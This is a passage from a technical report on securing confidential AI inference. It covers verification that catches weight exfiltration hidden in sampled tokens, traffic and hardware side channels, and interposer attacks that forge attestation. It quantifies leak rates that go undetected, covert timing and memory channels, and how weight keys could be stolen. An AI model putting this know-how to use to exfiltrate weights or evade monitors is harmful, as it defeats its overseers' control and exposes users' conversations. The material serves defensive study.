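| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test detected every stream from the attacker without the seed and flagged no honest streams. It was much less consistent against the attacker with the seed. With Qwen3-32B, it detected every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but only 5.6% of those that leaked 0.010. With the other three models, it detected none of the streams at the lowest leak rate tested (between 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token).

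The two models that made it easiest for the attacker to hide, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had honest mismatch rates about three to four times those of the other two. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A small rounding difference may send a token to different parts and change its score more than it would in other models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

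They also criticise the rule of Rinberg and colleagues, which treats a token as dangerous if it is both implausible under the seed and outside the model's top choices. When they set the rule to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, it never caught the attacker who lacked the seed, but it raised an alarm in 98% to 100% of honest streams. Honest servers occasionally send a dangerous token because of rounding, while none of this attacker's tokens met both conditions. This is a serious weakness in an automatic alarm, but the later paper chose that alarm policy itself. Rinberg and colleagues had left each security team to decide how to combine the flags.

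The same experiment gives some evidence about the disputed false-positive rate. With Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% of honest streams triggered the old rule, about what we would expect if four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. The 250 answers had about 52,000 tokens in total, so if each of the four contained only one dangerous token, the rate was about 0.008%, close to the lower of the two published figures. This does not settle the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where every honest stream triggered an alarm.

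The 1% guarantee also requires the prompts, model, hardware and software to stay the same as during calibration, which must take place while the server is known to be honest. A change in what users ask about could require a new calibration. The 1,000 streams all came from the same 250 answers, so they show that the order of the answers made little difference, but not that a new service would get the same results. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of this paper and both earlier ones, so the method still needs testing by people who didn't help develop it.

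A larger calibration set might help. If none of 125 honest answers contains a mismatch above a threshold, the test still has to allow for such mismatches in up to 5.6% of honest answers. With 12,500 clean answers, that limit would fall to about 0.06%, so rare suspicious mismatches would count for more. A larger set would help less with models whose honest servers produce many such mismatches.

### What the remaining rate can carry

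Qwen3-30B-A3B shows what can get past the test. An attacker with the seed leaked 0.03 bits per token and was never caught. At about four bytes per token, a service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends 250 billion tokens, so the leak would be

250 billion × 0.03 bits = 7.5 billion bits, or about 0.94 GB a day

A 1 TB model would take about 1,070 days to leave, or roughly three years, compared with one day without the check.

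Exporting a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If that key decrypts the weights, an intruder who already has an encrypted copy could recover the whole model.

The test missed this leak over 250 answers, but the experiment did not check whether it would still do so over three years. Those answers totalled about 70,000 tokens and could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take nearly a trillion answers of the same length. Over that many answers, the test would eventually detect mismatch rates even slightly above those it allows for honest servers. But if the attacker stayed below those rates, the evidence would never build up, however long the test ran.

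Sampling creates another gap because the test counts only the answers it checks. Suppose a checker examines one answer in a thousand and catches the attacker who lacks the seed after 14 checks. By then the server has sent about 14,000 answers. At 500 tokens each and 0.12 bits per token, they could carry 105 KB, which is a negligible fraction of the weights but enough for more than 3,000 keys. Checking every answer before release would reduce this leakage, but it would take more computing and delay every user.

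An operator should therefore protect small secrets by keeping them off the model server as far as possible and replacing them regularly. The operator can also reduce the number of near-ties an attacker can use. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server choose among several plausible tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The server and the checker could still disagree about which tokens are plausible, but probably less often.

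The results are also a reason to keep the seed away from the software that runs the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention an isolated sampler, a separate program that handles the random numbers. They do not assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the entire server, so they also tested an attacker who knows the seed.

### Re-running confidential requests

The checker needs the prompt in plaintext because it cannot run the model on ciphertext. The provider's staff could operate the checker in an ordinary service, but in a confidential service this would give them the conversations that the TEE is supposed to hide, so the checker has to run in a TEE too.

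Rinberg and colleagues suggest a TEE for a different reason, which is to prove that the checker is running the right code. A confidential service needs it for both purposes. One possible arrangement is:

1. The user encrypts the prompt for a gate that runs in its own attested TEE, separate from the model server.
2. The gate creates the seed and sends it with the prompt to the model server.
3. The model server returns the answer, and the gate encrypts it for the user.
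4. The gate secretly selects some requests and sends their prompts, answers and seeds to the checker over an encrypted link.
5. The checker re-runs them in another TEE with its own copy of the weights and reports only whether the evidence has reached the alarm level.

The gate records the answer it sends, so a compromised model server can't log one answer and deliver another. In this version, the model server receives the seed, so it is in the position of the better-informed attacker. Moving the sampling into the gate would prevent that, but the gate would then have to help choose every token.

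The checker's TEE also holds the weights in readable form, and the key server has to approve its code as well. Because the checker reads prompts written by strangers, running the same software as the model server is risky: a malicious prompt that takes over the server could also take over the checker when it re-runs the prompt. Rinberg and colleagues recommend simple code for the checker, since it does not need to be fast. But different code can reproduce the server's arithmetic less closely, which makes the comparison less precise. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different serving program, the differences seen with an honest server became about as large as those from a deliberate change to the model's settings.

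Users would also have to accept that a second program reads some of their conversations. The checker only compares tokens, without classifying the content as a safety classifier would, and it can delete each record afterward. But a service that promises to delete everything after answering would have to run the check before the session ends or change its promise. An alarm can identify a server rather than a person, so the operator can shut that server down without opening anyone's conversation. Rinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether one account is involved by counting flagged tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly.

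The checker's report could carry stolen data, as safety alerts and status reports could, so Rinberg and colleagues propose blocking everything in it except the pass-or-fail decision. If the checker can send only one decision an hour, an attacker who controls it can send at most 24 bits a day and would need almost 11 days to send a 256-bit key.

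## What the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal

Inference verification checks the words of an answer, but the host also sees the size and timing of the encrypted messages that carry them. An outsider can use this side channel to infer what an honest user and an honest model are discussing. Compromised software inside the TEE can also use the timing as a covert channel to an accomplice. Most published measurements are of the side channel.

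### How encrypted messages show the length of words

TLS splits data into records and encrypts each one. With the ciphers it usually uses, an encrypted record is as long as the original data plus a constant:

encrypted size = original size + C

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, stress that TLS normally exposes the size and timing of encrypted traffic, and that this is not a flaw in the encryption. The exposure matters for chat services because most of them stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it.

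*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that DeepSeek's chatbot added 102 bytes of fixed data to each token. The last column below shows what someone watching the connection would see if a short sentence were sent this way.

| Token | Characters, including the space before it | Size on the network (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 105 |
| meeting | 8 | 110 |
| begins | 7 | 109 |
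| at | 3 | 105 |
| noon | 5 | 107 |

The observer subtracts 102 from each size and gets 3, 8, 7, 3, 5. "Starts" and "begins" are the same length, so the observer cannot tell which verb the model used. But few natural sentences fit a long series of lengths, and a language model can guess which of them are likely.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, did this to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They trained a language model on the assistants' writing style to recover the text from the lengths, using earlier sentences as context. It reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to every streamed token.

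### Recognising a topic

Whisper Leak, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, tries to recognise one sensitive topic without recovering any text. They asked 28 commercially hosted models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, each repeated 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted records and tested them on phrasings they had held back.

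A score of 100% means that a classifier found every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models, but only 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models. Size usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

The paper's most alarming projection is less certain. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, on a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation. But even if a classifier wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could still be about one in 3,900. That would produce two or three false alarms for every target conversation on the network, including the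 ones the classifier missed. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding like Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

### What later tests found

Zhang, Wu and colleagues surveyed seven ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors run themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined tokens and padded them, so an observer of their chatbots saw only packets of several thousand bytes. The vendors' APIs, which other companies use to build products, grouped a few tokens but did not pad them. This lack of padding appears to conflict with the fix that McDonald and Bar Or credit to OpenAI, unless the survey's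 traffic dates from before August.

A company that builds its own chatbot on such an API can also undo the vendor's protection if its server receives tokens in groups but streams them to the user's browser one at a time. In tests with ten possible topics, a classifier identified the topic from GPT-4o's API traffic 73% of the time for medical questions and 81% for legal ones. With a chatbot built on the same kind of API, accuracy rose to 92% for medical questions and 89% for legal ones. A confidential service with a separate output gate could have the same problem, so the padding has to cover the last link to the user.

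Zhang, Wu and colleagues also say they recovered whole conversations in 95% of trials, but they counted a trial as successful if the result was at least 50% similar to the original. Their method starts by retrieving examples with similar traffic from a collection the attacker has made. Those examples alone scored about 69% on medical data and 52% on legal data, averaged across the paper's similarity measures, so a trial could count as successful when the method had only found a similar conversation.

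In a larger benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested which traffic features a defence would need to hide. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own servers. Their classifier identified the model in about 96% of cases, and removing either all packet-size features or all timing features made almost no difference. It could still use bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. When the model was held fixed, the classifier used response traffic alone to identify which of six kinds of request the user had made, with 67% accuracy compared with 17% by guessing.

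The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents at work on ten kinds of task. Even without any size features, classifiers identified the task from the timing of the agents' requests 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The classifiers only had to choose from a known list, which is easier than recognising an arbitrary activity on a real network.

### Leaks from faster serving

**Speculative decoding.** The server can send several tokens together when the small model has drafted them correctly, but only one when it has not. Message sizes therefore show which passages were easy to predict. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tested this in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), using a cloud server running vLLM more than 1,500 miles away. A classifier trained on the traffic patterns of 50 medical questions identified which one a user had asked 78% of the time when the model's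 answers varied little, and 24% of the time at a higher temperature, which made the answers vary more. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

Timing was much weaker evidence in the same test. The gaps between messages identified the question only 14% of the time, and 6% under a simulated heavy load. Rewording the questions made the size-based method less accurate. In separate tests on local models, its accuracy dropped to between 19% and 40%.

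**Shared caches.** Servers often save the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can test whether someone else recently sent a particular text by submitting it and timing how long the answer takes to start. This requires only an ordinary account, not access to the network.

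Slowing down that one answer doesn't solve the problem, because reusing cached text also lets every request waiting behind it finish earlier, as Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go*. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens brought forward all 16 requests in the queue by 68 to 69 milliseconds. They also replayed recorded customer traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity. There, they could tell from a single test whether the cache held a text of 256 tokens or more, and the rate of correct "yes" answers exceeded the rate of false ones by at least 98 percentage points.

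The attacker still has to guess the text. Sun and Xiao estimate that false alarms occur less than 0.61% of the time, but if only one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, most positive results could be wrong. The method is therefore better for checking for a known document than for discovering an unknown one.

Commercial APIs generally keep a separate cache for each organisation, workspace or account. vLLM can do this by adding a salt, a value that differs between customers, to the labels under which it stores cached text, so that one customer's request never matches another's entry. This closes the leak between accounts, but the server has to repeat work that accounts could otherwise share.

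**Batching.** A server also saves time by processing several users' tokens together. *Quantamination* (2026) describes a leak that can occur when the server rounds numbers to save memory and bases the rounding on the whole batch. One user's token can then slightly change the results for another user's token, and an attacker can use these changes to recover the other user's tokens one by one. The attack assumes that exactly two tokens, one from each user, share every step. The leak arises inside the calculation, so padding the network traffic would not prevent it. The operator would have to set the rounding separately for each request or avoid mixing customers in a batch.

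### Why these results apply to a TEE

The traffic studies used ordinary encrypted services or the researchers' own servers, not TEEs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says nobody has systematically studied leaks from speculative decoding or caches in TEEs. The main reason to expect these leaks in TEEs is how the systems work.

A TEE protects the memory where the model runs, but the model's answers leave through the same kind of encrypted connection that a service without a TEE uses. If the software sends one token per record, the record sizes are the same with or without a TEE. Trail of Bits found that Meta's deployed TEE service did not hide the sizes of its answers. Caching also still affects timing inside a TEE, because a request that skips a calculation finishes sooner.

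The accuracy figures may not hold exactly for a confidential service, because encrypted transfers to the GPU change the timing. An attacker would need to train a classifier on that service's traffic, which any paying customer can collect. The host's measurements also contain less network noise than those of the distant observers in these studies, and it can watch the encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, which padding on the user's connection does not disguise.

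### Deliberate signals in the delays

Compromised software doesn't have to rely on patterns that arise by accident. It can choose when to send each message, and an accomplice who sees the connection can record the delays. The information this can carry depends on how many delays the accomplice can reliably tell apart. If there are D such delays and n messages, there are Dⁿ possible patterns, so the channel carries at most

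n × log₂ D bits

Suppose delays of up to 300 milliseconds would not seem unusual, and the accomplice can distinguish delays 100 milliseconds apart. Each message can then have one of four delays (0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds), which encodes two bits. The delays in a 500-token answer sent one token at a time could carry at most 1,000 bits, enough for three 256-bit keys. If the service sent the same answer in groups of 50 tokens, the delays of the ten messages could carry only 20 bits.

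For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, the limit would be

250 billion × 2 bits = 500 billion bits, or 62.5 GB a day

At that rate, exfiltrating a 1 TB model would take 16 days. The rate is an upper limit, and the accomplice would have to record every message at the source, as a dishonest host could. But it is about 67 times the 0.03 bits per token that escaped detection in the tests of inference verification, which assume there is no such channel. An egress cap would not slow the exfiltration, because delaying messages adds no bytes.

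Normal variation in timing reduces the number of distinguishable delays, but like the noise Lampson considered, it only slows the message down.

The more reliable remedy is to let a separate trusted gate control the timing instead of the suspect software. The gate can collect tokens from the model server and release them on a fixed schedule. Because only one delay is possible, the timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The gate has to send a dummy record when the server falls behind, since a gap would also be a signal.

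The length of an answer can still carry information. If an answer can end after any number of records from 1 to 512, its length can carry nine bits, and 29 answers could carry a 256-bit key. If the gate pads every answer to one of four standard lengths, each length carries at most two bits, and sending the key takes at least 128 answers.

### What the defences cost

The next table compares measured results, but the studies used different attacks, so the accuracy figures are only comparable within a row.

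| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of 0 to 48 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | Close to guessing for two decoding methods; from 100% to about 30% for a third | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text and padding |
| Every message padded to 1,024 bytes (Wei and colleagues) | Down to guessing | 230 times as many bytes |
| Groups of five tokens, GPT-4o mini (McDonald and Bar Or) | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
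| Tokens from 20 decoding rounds sent together (Wei and colleagues) | From 65% to 9% for one method, but only from 100% to 52% for another | About 20 times as long between updates |
| Dummy messages, GPT-4o mini (McDonald and Bar Or) | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random delays against cache tests (Sun and Xiao) | Advantage reduced to 10 percentage points | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, on average |

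Random padding adds little overhead and doesn't slow the user down, but its effect is limited because an observer can look for patterns across many messages, and it leaves the timing unchanged. When McDonald and Bar Or tested it on Microsoft's service, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They thought the remaining risk was probably not practical to exploit with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that.

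Fixed-size records are stronger because they make every message look the same size. An observer can still see how many messages are sent and when, so *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) classifies fixed-length padding as a defence that hides only size.

Sending tokens in groups reduces what both size and timing reveal, and it cuts traffic because fewer messages need headers. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception that they could not explain. They found that some services that already grouped tokens remained vulnerable, so an operator should test a group size on its own traffic.

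Constant-rate release sends records of a fixed size at fixed times. McDonald and Bar Or consider it strong protection, but one that uses a lot of bandwidth and adds long delays. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the gate releases 20, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds instead of 10. Releasing 50 a second would avoid most of that wait, but the gate would send more dummy records whenever the server was busy.

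Random delay is a poor substitute because an attacker can average it out over repeated tests or compare many requests at once. Delaying only the first token can even create a new clue. *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defence against cache tests, points out that the model keeps generating tokens during the delay, which then come out in a burst. To avoid this burst, the gate has to pace the whole answer.

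### When padding uses up an egress cap

Padding conflicts with an egress cap because it adds to the traffic that the cap limits. The example below starts from a service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 500-token answers of 2 KB each. The last column shows how long a thief would need to send a 1 TB model if the operator raised the cap just enough to fit the padded traffic.

| How the service sends an answer | Bytes per answer | Daily traffic | Time to send the model |
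|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, without padding | 2 KB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| One token per 1,024-byte record | 512 KB | 256 TB | 5.6 minutes |
| 50 tokens per 1,024-byte record | 10 KB | 5 TB | 4.7 hours |
| Whole answer in one 4,096-byte record | 4 KB | 2 TB | 12 hours |

If the operator instead left the cap at 1 TB and padded every token separately, the service could deliver only one answer in 256.

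The comparison leaves out the fixed data around each message. With 102 bytes of fixed data per token, as in DeepSeek's chatbot, the unpadded answer would be 53 KB, and padding each token would multiply the traffic by about ten instead of 256. But a cap on the network link would have to allow for that fixed data even without padding. Sending fewer, larger records therefore helps with both problems, but makes the chat less responsive.

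A trusted gate can avoid much of the conflict between padding traffic and capping output by counting the model's bytes before adding padding. The gate should create the padding itself, because a compromised model server could fill the padding with stolen data. The host can't tell padding from text, so any backup cap it applies at the link still has to be large enough for both.

### Who connects, and when

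Even a perfectly padded stream shows which address contacted an AI service and when. Over weeks, an observer can learn when someone works, how often they use the service and how long their sessions last. If a lawyer starts a long session just after a client's arrest, an observer could guess that it concerns the case without reading any of the text.

Sending dummy traffic all day would hide these times, but at 20 records a second of 1,024 bytes each, each user would receive about 1.8 GB a day. A user who reads ten answers a day needs only about 20 KB of text. Continuous traffic could suit a fixed link between two data centres, but it is impractical for most phone users.

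A relay can hide the sender's address from the host with less overhead. The user's device encrypts a request for the TEE and sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay forwards the request, still encrypted, from its own address, so the host can't tell whose device sent it. The relay's operator can see who sent the request but can't read it. This only works if the request doesn't also identify the user through an account or a payment, so the service needs an anonymous credential to check that the user is entitled to an answer.

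If the relay and the host share their logs, they can match requests by size and time. Sending data in fixed-size records makes this harder, particularly when many people use the relay at once. The relay can also see the pattern of the answer, so it could try to recognise the topic, as an internet provider could. Tor, which passes traffic through several relays, uses fixed units of 512 bytes, but Pouryousef and colleagues note that earlier researchers could still recognise which websites people visited through it.

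A relay can also weaken the separation between caches. Sun and Xiao warn that some relays present many customers to the provider as a single account, so those customers share a cache. To prevent this, the relay or the user's software must supply a different salt for each person. If a person's salt stayed the same, the host's software could link their requests, so a privacy service would do better to choose a new salt for each session.

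## What the host and the hardware still reveal

Padding and relays disguise what crosses the network, but the host also runs the machine that contains the TEE. It supplies the TEE's memory, schedules its processor time and carries its data to disks and GPUs. Each of these jobs lets the host observe something about the work inside without breaking encryption. A person who can open the machine can learn more, and in 2025 researchers used cheap equipment to extract the keys that sign attestation reports.

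### Why the location of a memory read matters

A host can't read a private page, but it can find out when the TEE uses one. The host manages the machine's physical memory, so it must be able to withdraw a page and return it later. If the TEE tries to use a withdrawn page, the processor pauses the virtual machine and gives the host the page's address. The host and the TEE also share the processor's caches, which hold recently used data. Access times depend on whether the data is already cached, so the host can use timing to narrow a read from a 4,096-byte page to a 64-byte line.

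These observations can reveal something about the text because several steps in running a language model use the text to decide where in memory to read. They would reveal little about a program that always read the same memory in the same order.

| Step | What the software reads | What an observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a prompt into tokens | Table entries that match pieces of the text | The prompt |
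| Embedding lookup | One row of a table for each token | Each token |
| Sparse calculation | Weights of the neurons that respond to the current token | The token, with the help of a copy of the model |
| Choosing experts | Weights of the few sub-networks selected for the token | The topic, or parts of the text |

The embedding lookup is the simplest case. A model begins by replacing each token with a row of numbers from a table, so the location of the row reveals the token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *I Know What You Said* that shared caches can expose the values and positions of tokens this way, in both the user's text and the model's. They studied models running on local computers rather than in TEEs.

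### Prompts recovered from Intel TDX

Intel designed TDX to make this kind of observation difficult. The host cannot edit the page tables for private memory, and the TDX Module has a defence against single-stepping, which means interrupting a program after every instruction to observe it. *TDXploit* showed that a host could still single-step a TDX virtual machine, at one step every 3.7 milliseconds, and watch its cache use. The researchers recovered an encryption key from a table-based version of the AES cipher after 8,986 encryptions, and they obtained the secrets behind one-time login codes from a single run.

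*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) applied similar observations to language models. The host in this attack controls the hypervisor but uses only the shared cache and the functions TDX provides for managing virtual machines. The software in the TEE is unmodified and does not cooperate. The attack reconstructed prompts from one recording of the tokenizer's memory reads, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

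The researchers worked with three generations of Intel Xeon processors, under conditions that favoured the attacker. They gave each virtual machine a single virtual processor and fixed the clock speed to reduce timing noise. A busy server with many processors would probably give a less clear recording. The attacker must also first find the tokenizer's table in memory. *OTRO* (2026), a proposed defence, explains that the attacker does this once by sending their own prompts, and that the result stays valid until the program restarts. On a public service, the host could send those prompts as an ordinary customer.

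Moving the model to a GPU doesn't remove this leak, because services usually run the tokenizer on the CPU. The software that converts the answer's tokens back into text also looks up each token in a table, so an auditor should check that step too.

Intel replied in April 2026 that the attack relies on memory reads that depend on secret data, and that developers can prevent it in software inside the TEE by following its guidance (*TDXRay*, 2026). Hornetz and colleagues agree that software can help, and they built a tokenizer whose memory reads do not depend on the text. But they found that application developers lack practical tools for detecting such leaks, and they want hardware changes in the long run.

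### Recovering answers from skipped calculations

Some serving programs save time by skipping parts of a calculation that would come to zero. In many models, only a minority of the neurons in a layer are active for any given token. The program can skip reading the other neurons' weights, so which memory pages it reads depends on the token.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack PowerInfer, a serving program with this optimisation, running in an Intel TDX virtual machine without a GPU. The attack recovered both prompts and answers, with BLEU scores above 0.95 for every model and dataset. BLEU measures how closely two texts overlap, and 1 is an exact match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

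The attack needed to watch only 100 neurons in the first layer. A rough calculation shows how so few can be enough. If a neuron responds to 10% of tokens, learning whether it responded gives at most

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

One hundred such neurons could therefore reveal up to 47 bits per token, and identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. Real neurons overlap in what they respond to, so the actual figure is lower. Jo and colleagues compensated by running their own copy of the model to predict likely next words, then checking which prediction fitted the observed pattern.

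The attacker therefore needs the model's weights, which are easy to get when a service runs a public model. The attack also worked when the customer had added a private LoRA adapter, although the researchers then had to watch 400 neurons. Jo and colleagues leave attacks on unknown models to future work, so an owner who keeps the weights secret has some protection against this method. The attack also doesn't work on a model that runs entirely on a GPU, because the driver inside the TEE manages the GPU's memory and the host can't withdraw its pages.

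### Experts and power use

In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of expert for each token can also reveal something about the text. *MoEcho* (2025) inferred these choices from shared hardware and used them to recover users' prompts and models' answers. In one test of reconstructing answers, the success rate was only 0.8% lower when the experts were inferred from memory activity on the processor than when they were known directly.

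*CipherGenome* (2026) measured how much even a summary of these choices can reveal. It describes a genomics model that runs on encrypted data without a TEE, but whose coordinating server has to know how many tokens each expert receives. From those counts alone, a classifier picked the correct source organism from 16 groups 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by guessing, and longer inputs leaked more.

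Power-saving hardware can also reveal which experts a model selects. Intel's recent processors have a unit for multiplying matrices that powers down when idle and takes time to power back up. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used the resulting delays to identify which of two experts a small test model had selected, and was right every time. One expert had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The signal weakened as the two became more alike, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a large model with many experts of equal size.

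An attacker near the machine can also measure its electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the current in the chip. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) did this to a small device outside a data centre and reconstructed prompts with an average similarity in meaning of 0.82, where 1 is identical. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so a guess with the wrong word could still have scored well. The device was not a TEE, and a server with many users would produce a signal that is much harder to interpret.

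### What NVIDIA's GPU link exposes

Data moving between the processor and an H100 GPU passes through shared memory in encrypted form. Gu and colleagues examined what stays readable around that data and found several weaknesses, but they did not recover any prompts, answers or weights.

The clearest finding is that the commands the driver sends to the GPU's system processor have encrypted contents but unencrypted headers. A table listing the memory addresses of every command slot is also unencrypted, and a host that finds it can follow each command as it arrives. One header field gives the command's length in blocks, and when that length is more than one block, the host can often work out the command's type. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

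Timing also reveals a little about the size of transfers. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the system processor, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time whatever their size, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. These are management transfers, not the bulk copies that carry weights and prompts. The researchers suggest making every command take the same time or adding random delays. Constant timing is stronger, for the same reason as with network traffic.

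The researchers also scanned the GPU's control registers, which the host can reach over PCIe. In confidential mode, all but 1,042 of them (0.02%) returned zero or an error. These exceptions worried the researchers because NVIDIA does not publish what the registers do, and they asked the company to explain why these need to stay readable.

Gu and colleagues label some of their concerns as speculation. The GPU's security processor can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so the signals it sends to report finished work are unprotected, and a host could alter them. They could not find out why NVIDIA designed the processor this way. They also found that the driver creates a key for erasing GPU memory but never uses it, and guessed that NVIDIA might later use it to encrypt the erasing commands.

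The researchers reported all of this to NVIDIA. They also noticed that a newer driver used a separate signing key for erasing memory, while an earlier version had reused a key from another task.

If a mixture-of-experts model doesn't fit on the GPU, a designer might keep some experts in the processor's memory and copy them over when needed. This can create a larger leak than any of those above. Encryption hides the weights, but the size and order of the copies could reveal which experts each token used. Keeping all the experts on the GPU avoids this, as does copying them in a fixed order.

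### Deliberate signals through memory

Compromised software can use page accesses to send data to a dishonest host. If the program touches one of 1,024 agreed pages at a time, each choice carries 10 bits. At 1,000 choices a second, the channel would carry 10,000 bits a second. Sending a 256-bit key would take 26 milliseconds, while a 1 TB model would take about 25 years. At 100,000 choices a second, the model would take about three months.

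Data leaked through page accesses never enters shared memory or the network tunnel, so an output gate can't log, filter or cap it. Rewriting the tokenizer doesn't help either, because the attacker controls the code that chooses which pages to access. Erebor and Ryoan both treat leaks of this kind as out of scope. The main protection is to keep the most valuable keys out of any virtual machine that runs complex software.

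### Repeated ciphertext

Memory encryption on current server processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer who sees ciphertexts A, B, A, A can't decrypt them, but knows that the first, third and fourth values were the same. If the observer learns what A stands for, they can read all three.

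*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains why manufacturers accepted deterministic encryption. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers avoided it, but supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server version uses it and supports up to 1 TB, which a large model needs.

Intel and AMD both try to stop the host's software from seeing the ciphertext. On Intel's TDX machines, a host that reads private memory gets a fixed pattern instead. AMD added ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 server processors after earlier attacks. Without such protection, the data at risk includes model weights. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used ciphertext to extract a model's weights.

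Neither measure protects the wires that carry the ciphertext between the processor and the memory chips. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed that someone with physical access could read the unencrypted addresses on those wires and learn which memory a program was using. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such equipment but built their own for under $1,000.

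### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic. Battering RAM alters the signals so that the processor accesses a different part of memory from the one it addressed.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What the attacker needed | What the researchers obtained |
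|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Less than €50 and limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory, including the ability to read and write SGX memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Less than $1,000 and physical access | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Less than $1,000, physical access and control of the operating system kernel | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program on AMD |

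KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that Intel and AMD fixed an earlier attack by the same team in software, but that the new one exploits the hardware design itself. Intel accepts that an attacker could use either Battering RAM or WireTap to target SGX attestation keys. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* confirms that researchers extracted such a key with WireTap, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says they did so within 45 minutes.

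TEE.fail matters most for confidential hosting because it works on the newer machines that run TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attack requires control of the kernel, but this is a small obstacle because the threat model already gives the host that control. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reproduces a description of a three-minute attack, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time required at about 15 minutes.

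The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing keys of a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. If a program signs messages or logs with a key in its own memory, that key could still be at risk.

### What a forged attestation report can do

An attacker who has stolen an Intel attestation key no longer needs a TEE. On an ordinary computer, the attacker can create a report containing the key server's challenge, the hash of the approved loader and the attacker's own public key, then sign it with the stolen key. The report passes every check, so the server sends the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

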